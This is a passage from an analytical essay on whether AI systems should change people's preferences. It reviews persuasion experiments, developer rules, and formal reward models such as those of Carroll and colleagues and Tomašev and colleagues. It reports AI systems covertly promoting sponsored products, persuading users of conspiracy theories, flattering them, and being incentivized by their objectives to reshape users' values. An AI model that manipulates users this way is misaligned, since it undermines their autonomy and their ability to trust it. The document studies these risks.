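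Many of the people who acted against their values had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted. Some regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". Ines could easily make this mistake. If she sent her sister a graceful letter of reconciliation that she hadn't written herself, her sister might visit before Ines was ready to forgive her.

### Whether people become more alike

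If millions of people consult the same few systems, they might also start to think alike. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested this with 2,582 people who wrote about public controversies while an AI suggested sentence endings that favored one side. The topics included the death penalty and fracking, according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026). Participants' own opinions moved toward the AI's side. They moved more than when people read the same suggestions as ordinary text, partly because participants had worked the AI's views into their own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) likewise reports randomized trials in which AI made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed.

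Rahman and colleagues found that each model gave very similar replies to different people, and that people reused words and ideas from their own conversations. Yet neither the advice people gave nor the way they ranked their values became detectably more alike. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest convergence. Everyone's advice and values could also have shifted in the same direction without becoming more alike.

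Both patterns matter for Nozick's framework, which depends on people wanting different kinds of life. If their values converged, they would want fewer kinds. A shift shared by everyone would keep the variety, but it could make a whole population more ambitious, for example, without any person seeming unusual.

### What people keep when they find out

Some changes survive when people learn how they came about, and others do not. Few studies have measured this directly.

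People most clearly rejected their new beliefs in the experiment where an AI talked them into conspiracy theories. Afterward, the researchers told participants they had been misled and corrected the false claims. Belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Participants were evidently not attached to their new beliefs, although they had seen contrary evidence as well as learned that they had been misled.

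Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found something closer to acceptance. They let 2,012 readers choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four noticed any bias. When offered a dollar in place of their book, roughly a third of participants kept the book, and that share fell by only about five percentage points when the researchers explained the trick and asked again. But a free book is a minor matter, and participants may have liked their book without approving of how they came to choose it.

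Warning people has had mixed results. It made no detectable difference in the conspiracy dialogues, and a "Sponsored" label with a warning lowered the share of people choosing promoted books only to 55.5%, a drop that could have been chance. In contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect by about 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. Warning users of the writing assistant before or after the task did not undo their shift in opinion. So people don't necessarily endorse a change that survives disclosure, because they may know that an assistant is biased and still be unable to tell which of their opinions came from it.

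In the real conversations, people who had sent messages Claude drafted often regretted it, but most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs kept believing them, and users rated those conversations more favorably than average. If we judged the change by asking these people whether they were glad of it, we would end up approving a delusion.

None of this evidence covers the changes that matter most in Ines's case. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a couple of months, while people may use these systems for decades. *Tailored to you* found that people felt closer to the AI and told it more about themselves as sessions went on, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't know whether the effects they found would grow or level off over years. Nobody has tested whether AI makes people more forgiving in general, or less loyal. An AI can plausibly change what Ines believes about the debts and how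 willing she is to write to her sister this week, but we don't know whether ten years of such conversations would cool her temperament.

### What developers tell their systems to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on influencing users. Anthropic's constitution, released in January 2026, asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones Claude would not make, and to care about their long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes. It also asks Claude not to flatter people, exploit their psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection.

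The 2025 versions of OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, forbid the assistant from ever steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts. They forbid flattery too. The assistant may push back if a request seems to conflict with the user's own long-term goals, but the user makes the final decision.

Both companies come closest to letting each person choose how to change. Neither asks its system to protect people's present characters or to improve them. Anthropic leans slightly more toward idealized wishes, because it appeals to what people would endorse on reflection. Under either company's rules, an AI could tell Ines about the debts and help her write to her sister if she asked, but it could not secretly work to make her forgive.

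These rules mostly concern what a system is trying to do, so they would cover the chatbot that Teng and colleagues used. They would probably not cover the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, because those chatbots were already instructed not to advocate anything. Claude would have had nothing to disclose, since neither it nor the user had reason to think the conversation had changed anything. A developer could find such effects only by measuring users' values before and after conversations, as the researchers did.

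A different problem for the rules against flattery is that users like it. Developers often train models partly on people's ratings, which can reward the behavior the rules forbid. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations meant to prompt an AI to take over someone's judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often the AI did this.

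## Writing the choice into an AI's objective

If an AI learns from people's ratings and can also change the people who give them, its developer has to decide whose ratings count. Suppose Ines rates an AI's help every evening for ten years, and the AI makes her calmer over that time. The developer could have the AI maximize the ratings of the original Ines, the calmer Ines, or Ines as she is each evening. These instructions could lead the AI to treat her temperament differently. The developer faces this decision even if the objective leaves out preference change, because the AI still needs somebody's preferences to score its actions.

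Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It extends the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a series of steps. A reward function gives each event a score, and it normally stays fixed. The extended model has these parts:

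- s, the state of the world
- θ (theta), the state of the person's mind, including her preferences, beliefs and moods
- a, the AI's action
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s′ and θ′
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that a person in state θ gives to what happened

The AI's actions can change θ, and the same event can get different scores under different values of θ. If the two sisters spent Christmas together, the present Ines might score the day −5 and a calmer Ines +5.

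Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is best according to every θ that the person could reach. If one policy is best according to all of them, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to choose which θ the AI should optimize for.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original views. Bob with his original views and Bob as a conspiracy theorist score each step as follows.

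| Who is scoring | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he somehow comes to believe it, while the influenced Bob always does. The AI's best policy over three steps depends on which Bob's preferences are used to score it.

| Objective | Doing nothing | Influencing Bob | AI's choice |
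|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Influence him |
| Final reward: Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Influence him |
| Initial reward, if Bob starts with his original views | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Initial reward, if Bob starts out influenced | −300 | 300 | Keep influencing him |

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob loses 100 points at first and then gains 100 a step, so after three steps it is 70 points better than doing nothing. Final reward doesn't count the objection Bob had before he was influenced, and influencing him would score higher than doing nothing even if there were only one step.

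Initial reward protects Bob if the AI learns his preferences while he still holds his original views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI will keep him one, and if he happened to give up those beliefs, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences might not help, because by then he would be asking for more conspiracy theories.

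Developers already use methods that roughly resemble these objectives. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to judge answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward and may encourage flattery. A developer who first learns a person's preferences and then trains an AI to satisfy them uses something like initial reward.

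A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob's numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were that bad, the original Bob should score it low enough to outweigh the scores from all the later steps. But the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to both, which was also a problem for Pettigrew's rule.

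Another suggestion is to treat θ as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function. Someone would still have to decide which θ to use to score each step, and the most obvious choice is real-time reward again. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole histories, she can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function. She can therefore express any answer to whether an AI should change people in this mathematics, but she has to choose the answer on other grounds.

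### When changing people pays

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know how she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with a policy of inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it makes θ develop differently than inaction would. The change could be an unintended side effect.

They also prove that real-time reward creates such an incentive in a broad class of cases. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, the AI can move her permanently from the first to the second, and the effects of its actions are certain. If her best long-run average score is higher with the change than without it, changing her is optimal whenever the AI plans far enough ahead. For example, if Ines would average 5 points a day as she is and 6 if she were calmer, the AI could lose 1,000 points by changing her and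 make up the loss in about three years.

Bostrom and Ord answered worries about the burdens of transition by arguing that societies would bear them once and keep the benefits. The same reasoning would lead an AI to lower people's standards if that were the easiest way to raise their scores.

Making the AI plan only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives. An AI that plans nine steps ahead cannot plan influence that takes ten, and influence that brings rewards slowly may not be worth starting. But a short horizon can make the AI ignore later harms. A sensational headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so an AI that planned only one step ahead would keep choosing sensational headlines. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

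### Holding people to their first preferences

An AI that optimizes initial reward keeps serving a person's first preferences but may change almost everything else about them, so it suits someone who wants to preserve people less well than it looks. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant encourages him. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it. An AI that serves his first preferences will keep him writing, although he now scores every step at −10. It has changed his life and his preferences to satisfy an earlier self who, in Parfit's sense, no longer exists.

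Final reward does no better, because the AI's best policy under it is to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop. Derek goes back to being an ambitious man who isn't a poet, and he then approves of all the years of poetry.

Optimizing for people's initial reward can stop them from developing new tastes. In another example, a person and a robot work together in a video game about running a kitchen. The person starts out caring only about delivering finished dishes, but he comes to like handling onions if he does it. At one point, carrying an onion across the room would be convenient for him and would help the team's score. The robot blocks his way because he would deliver fewer dishes if he came to like handling onions, and his initial preferences give onions no value.

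A benevolent AI that followed this rule might discourage Ines from joining a choir in case she came to like singing more than visiting people. Few people who want to preserve human nature would want that, since trying things and coming to like them is part of human nature.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each one implies for Bob and Derek, assuming Bob starts with his original views, and which position on changing people it most resembles.

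| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Closest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influenced | Left alone | Transforming, if the changed person gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influenced | Made a poet until the last step | Transforming |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Made a poet | Preserving first preferences |
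| Natural shifts | The person as he would have been by then without the AI | Left alone | Made a poet | Preserving people's natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Left alone | Left alone | Preserving |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Made a poet | None, since it takes no account of who he will become |
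| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer has chosen | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Idealizing, if the designer chooses an idealized self |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Left alone | Left alone | Preserving, in most cases |

Natural shifts is the most attractive of the objectives that favor preservation. If Ines would have mellowed with age anyway, the AI would gradually give more weight to the milder Ines's preferences. But it could never help her become better than she would have been without it, and as Derek's case shows, it doesn't prevent all harmful influence. Constrained real-time reward does rule out influence, but an AI that may not affect how anyone's preferences develop can hardly teach or advise people, and in most of the examples its best policy is to do nothing.

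Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's CEV under privileged reward, because it gives authority to what people would want under idealized conditions. But a person may not end up sharing even a well-chosen ideal. The AI would still have produced the miserable Derek even if the designer had given authority to the ambitious one.

### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires the AI's policy to score at least as high as inaction under every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one θ without becoming worse under another. This rule allows influence that all the person's possible selves agree is good, and it leaves none of them worse off, by their own standards, than if the AI had done nothing.

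Inaction always passes this test, because it can't be worse than itself, and often it is the only policy that passes. Any policy that shows Bob conspiracy theories is worse than inaction for the original Bob, so the AI leaves him alone. Likewise, if the present Ines didn't want a calmer temperament, her objection would rule it out, whatever the calmer Ines thought.

The rule allows one change in the paper's examples. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two. Every possible Charlie prefers this policy to inaction, so the rule allows it, even though it leaves him more anxious and less satisfied than before. The frightened Charlie scores his situation at −5 per step, while the original scored his at −1.

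The rule would become stricter as the AI became more powerful, because the AI could turn a person into many more kinds of people, each with a veto. It could presumably turn Ines into someone who welcomed cancer as a spiritual trial. Taken literally, the rule would then forbid the AI from curing her, even though she wants to live and the AI does not intend to change that. A workable version would have to exclude some possible selves, and whoever chose which ones would be deciding which changes to human nature were legitimate.

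What counts as inaction is also unclear. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. An AI that already ran hospitals and answered most people's questions would greatly change their lives and preferences by switching itself off. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an AI has no unambiguously good actions, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

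### Looking for a fixed point

Privileged reward needs a set of values that the AI can't alter. Without one, an AI instructed to serve human values could comply by changing those values. A capable AI would normally protect its own goals, since it would judge any change to them by the goals it already had. But an AI told to satisfy whatever people value could change people without changing its goal, just as a cook told to serve whatever the guests like best could obey by teaching them to like toast. The AI could choose which values it had to satisfy, and the most convenient would be simple and easy to satisfy. Genetic engineering and brain implants could change people much more than persuasion can.

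An AI's objective could be tied to the values people have before anyone tampers with them. This rule could exclude preferences produced by crude tampering, such as terrifying people, lying to them or addicting them to something, where the damage would be visible. But it doesn't identify a set of natural values, because every child's values depend partly on upbringing. Using the values of the hunter-gatherers among whom human nature evolved would still mean choosing among many different cultures. It is no easier to work out what people would value if AI had never influenced them, since people in a world without AI would have had to give it up, and would differ from us for that reason too.

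The values that people hold just before superintelligence arrives would at least be well documented. But those people will have had little reason to consider copying minds onto computers or redesigning temperaments, so their opinions would be least helpful on the questions a benevolent AI would raise. Making their values permanent would also preserve their prejudices and give one generation the kind of power over later ones that C. S. Lewis warned about.

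Having an AI follow an average of people's values over time only delays the problem. If the average covers the last hundred years and people's values move steadily in one direction, the average moves just as fast and stays about fifty years behind. Given enough time, the AI could still lead people to any values at all. Including everyone who has ever lived would make the average steadier, but it would also give a great deal of weight to people who saw nothing wrong with slavery.

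The AI could also settle doubtful cases by appealing to the tastes and moral feelings people inherit genetically. This wouldn't favor any particular culture, but it brings back a problem Cohen avoided, which is explaining why the results of evolution should have authority. If humans evolved a readiness to see their enemies as less than human, this standard would count against removing it.

If later generations can revise a fixed point in an AI's objective, an AI that influences them can get it revised. If they can't, the AI must resist them even when they change their minds for good reasons, just as the God Machine would stop an elected assembly from editing its permanent lists. It seems safer to fix rules about how an AI may change people and leave open what people will eventually value.

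### Limiting how people change

*Constructive Alignment*, published in July 2026, proposes rules of roughly this kind. It adds some detail to Carroll and colleagues' model by separating a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the AI's actions from the way designers present them. The AI still tries to improve her well-being, but only through policies that meet five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the AI may not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences, from momentary wants to abstract values.
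- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences may not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: on average, the AI may not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

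Epistemic integrity would settle Bob's case, because the conspiracy theories are false, but not Ines's, since she could become calmer without believing anything false. Reflective endorsement has a familiar weakness here, because the calmer Ines would be the one endorsing the change. Inner coherence might favor removing her grudge if it conflicted with her values, but removing those values would make her just as coherent.

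That leaves bounded influence as the main protection for her temperament. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time t, between her expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) must stay below a limit δ.

The paper describes δ as a limit on how fast she may change, but as written it limits how far she may ever be from the person she would otherwise have become, even if the change takes decades. A lasting change also counts against the budget at every step, so a permanent shift of 0.1 would use up a budget of 10 after 100 steps. These formulas therefore favor preservation much more than the paper's argument does, since the paper treats preference change as natural and often desirable.

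They are also too permissive. Suppose an AI tossed a coin to decide whether to make Ines far more forgiving or far less. Her expected preferences could stay the same, so Δ(t) would be zero, even though she was certain to change a great deal. Designers could fix both problems by measuring the change from one step to the next and comparing all the likely outcomes rather than their average.

They would still have to choose the limits and the baseline, which the paper leaves open. It suggests the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, but acknowledges that minimal intervention is a poor standard where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. With a budget near zero, the AI would preserve people almost exactly as they would have been, while a large enough budget would let it transform them. The proposal has no experiments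 behind it, and even good experiments couldn't determine how large the budget should be, because that depends on how much change is good for people.

### When society is changing too

People may also need to change because the world around them does. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, modeled this in another paper from July 2026. Each person has a personal AI that learns her values and also influences them. In its simplest form, the model consists of two equations:

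dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V stands for the person's values, M for the AI's record of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in her current society. The AI pulls her values toward its record with strength α, she learns from experience at rate w, and the AI updates its record at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge it could also be called a type of influence.

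If E moves at a steady speed, the person eventually follows it with a delay of (α + λ)/(λw) steps. At the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the AI had no pull on her. Raising α to 0.5 increases the delay to 120 steps. If α stays at 0.1 and the AI updates its record five times as fast, the delay falls to 24 steps.

The distance between the person's values and the AI's record of them doesn't depend on α. So her AI can seem to understand her as well as ever while both fall further behind, and she has no obvious reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery would make it harder to notice.

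They also simulated populations of people with personal AIs. After a large, sudden social change, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted. In the two equations above, the delay ends if society stops changing, because the AI's record catches up with the person and the pull disappears. But real societies keep changing, and people help to change them. When the model allows people's values to shape E in turn, a strong pull toward the past also slows social change. If institutions respond to people's values as fast as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even without the AI's pull, and at a third of that speed with the default settings.

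These results suggest that an AI may not preserve people simply by remembering what they value and acting on it. Another version of the model adds a pull toward the developer's values, such as those in a published constitution. Distinct groups then become more alike, even if they have little influence on one another.

The proposed remedy is an AI that weakens its pull and updates its record faster when a person has fallen behind. To do this, the AI would have to know E, and the model assumes that E is the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that anchoring people to their old values could protect them if society were abandoning human rights. Under the model, Sen's dominated housewife would count as well adapted if giving in made her life easier. If most of Ines's town became quick to forgive, her temperament would count as a delay to correct. The model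 can help predict how much an AI might slow people's adaptation, but it can't be used to decide which changes they should adapt to.

### The same numbers in another story

Carroll and colleagues give another example, with the same scores as Bob's. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, and an AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want it to, but when she is energized, she wants it to urge her on even on days when she will be too tired to welcome it. Many people who would have the AI leave Bob alone would let it urge Diana to exercise. But an objective that depends only on the scores must treat the two cases alike, so it can't produce both answers.

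The difference must lie in something the scores leave out. Diana presumably chose to have a trainer, and even when she is tired she can understand why exercise is good for her. Bob didn't ask anyone to change his view of the world, and the change would leave him with false beliefs. The designer could add such facts to the model, but would have to know beforehand which ones mattered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, would stop using preferences as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score leaves most of this out. Some values may not be comparable on one scale. They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. Many AI systems would fill different roles, and a general-purpose assistant would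 have to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

This handles Bob and Diana well, because a trainer's job includes pushing a reluctant client, while a news service's job doesn't include converting readers to conspiracy theories. It also gives sensible results for Ines. An ordinary assistant would probably treat her much as it would under Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing rules, while an AI therapist she had hired to help with her anger could challenge her much harder. Neither would be allowed to adjust her brain while she slept.

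The approach is less helpful for powers that no one has had before. A benevolent AI able to redesign temperaments could be compared to a doctor, a teacher or a parent. Doctors mostly restore health, teachers are supposed to change how their pupils think, and parents decide much of who their children become. Choosing among these roles would largely settle whether the AI should transform people. The people negotiating its standards would therefore disagree about the role for the same reasons they disagree about human nature. If they consulted the AI during the negotiations, it could also influence what they agreed to.

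Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People regularly help friends whose preferences are changing, and mostly do so acceptably, without a theory of which preferences count. That is a fair reason to expect an AI to manage ordinary cases, such as helping Ines decide whether to write to her sister. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would manage redesigning her temperament, because no friend has ever been able to do that, so people have had no practice judging when it would be acceptable.
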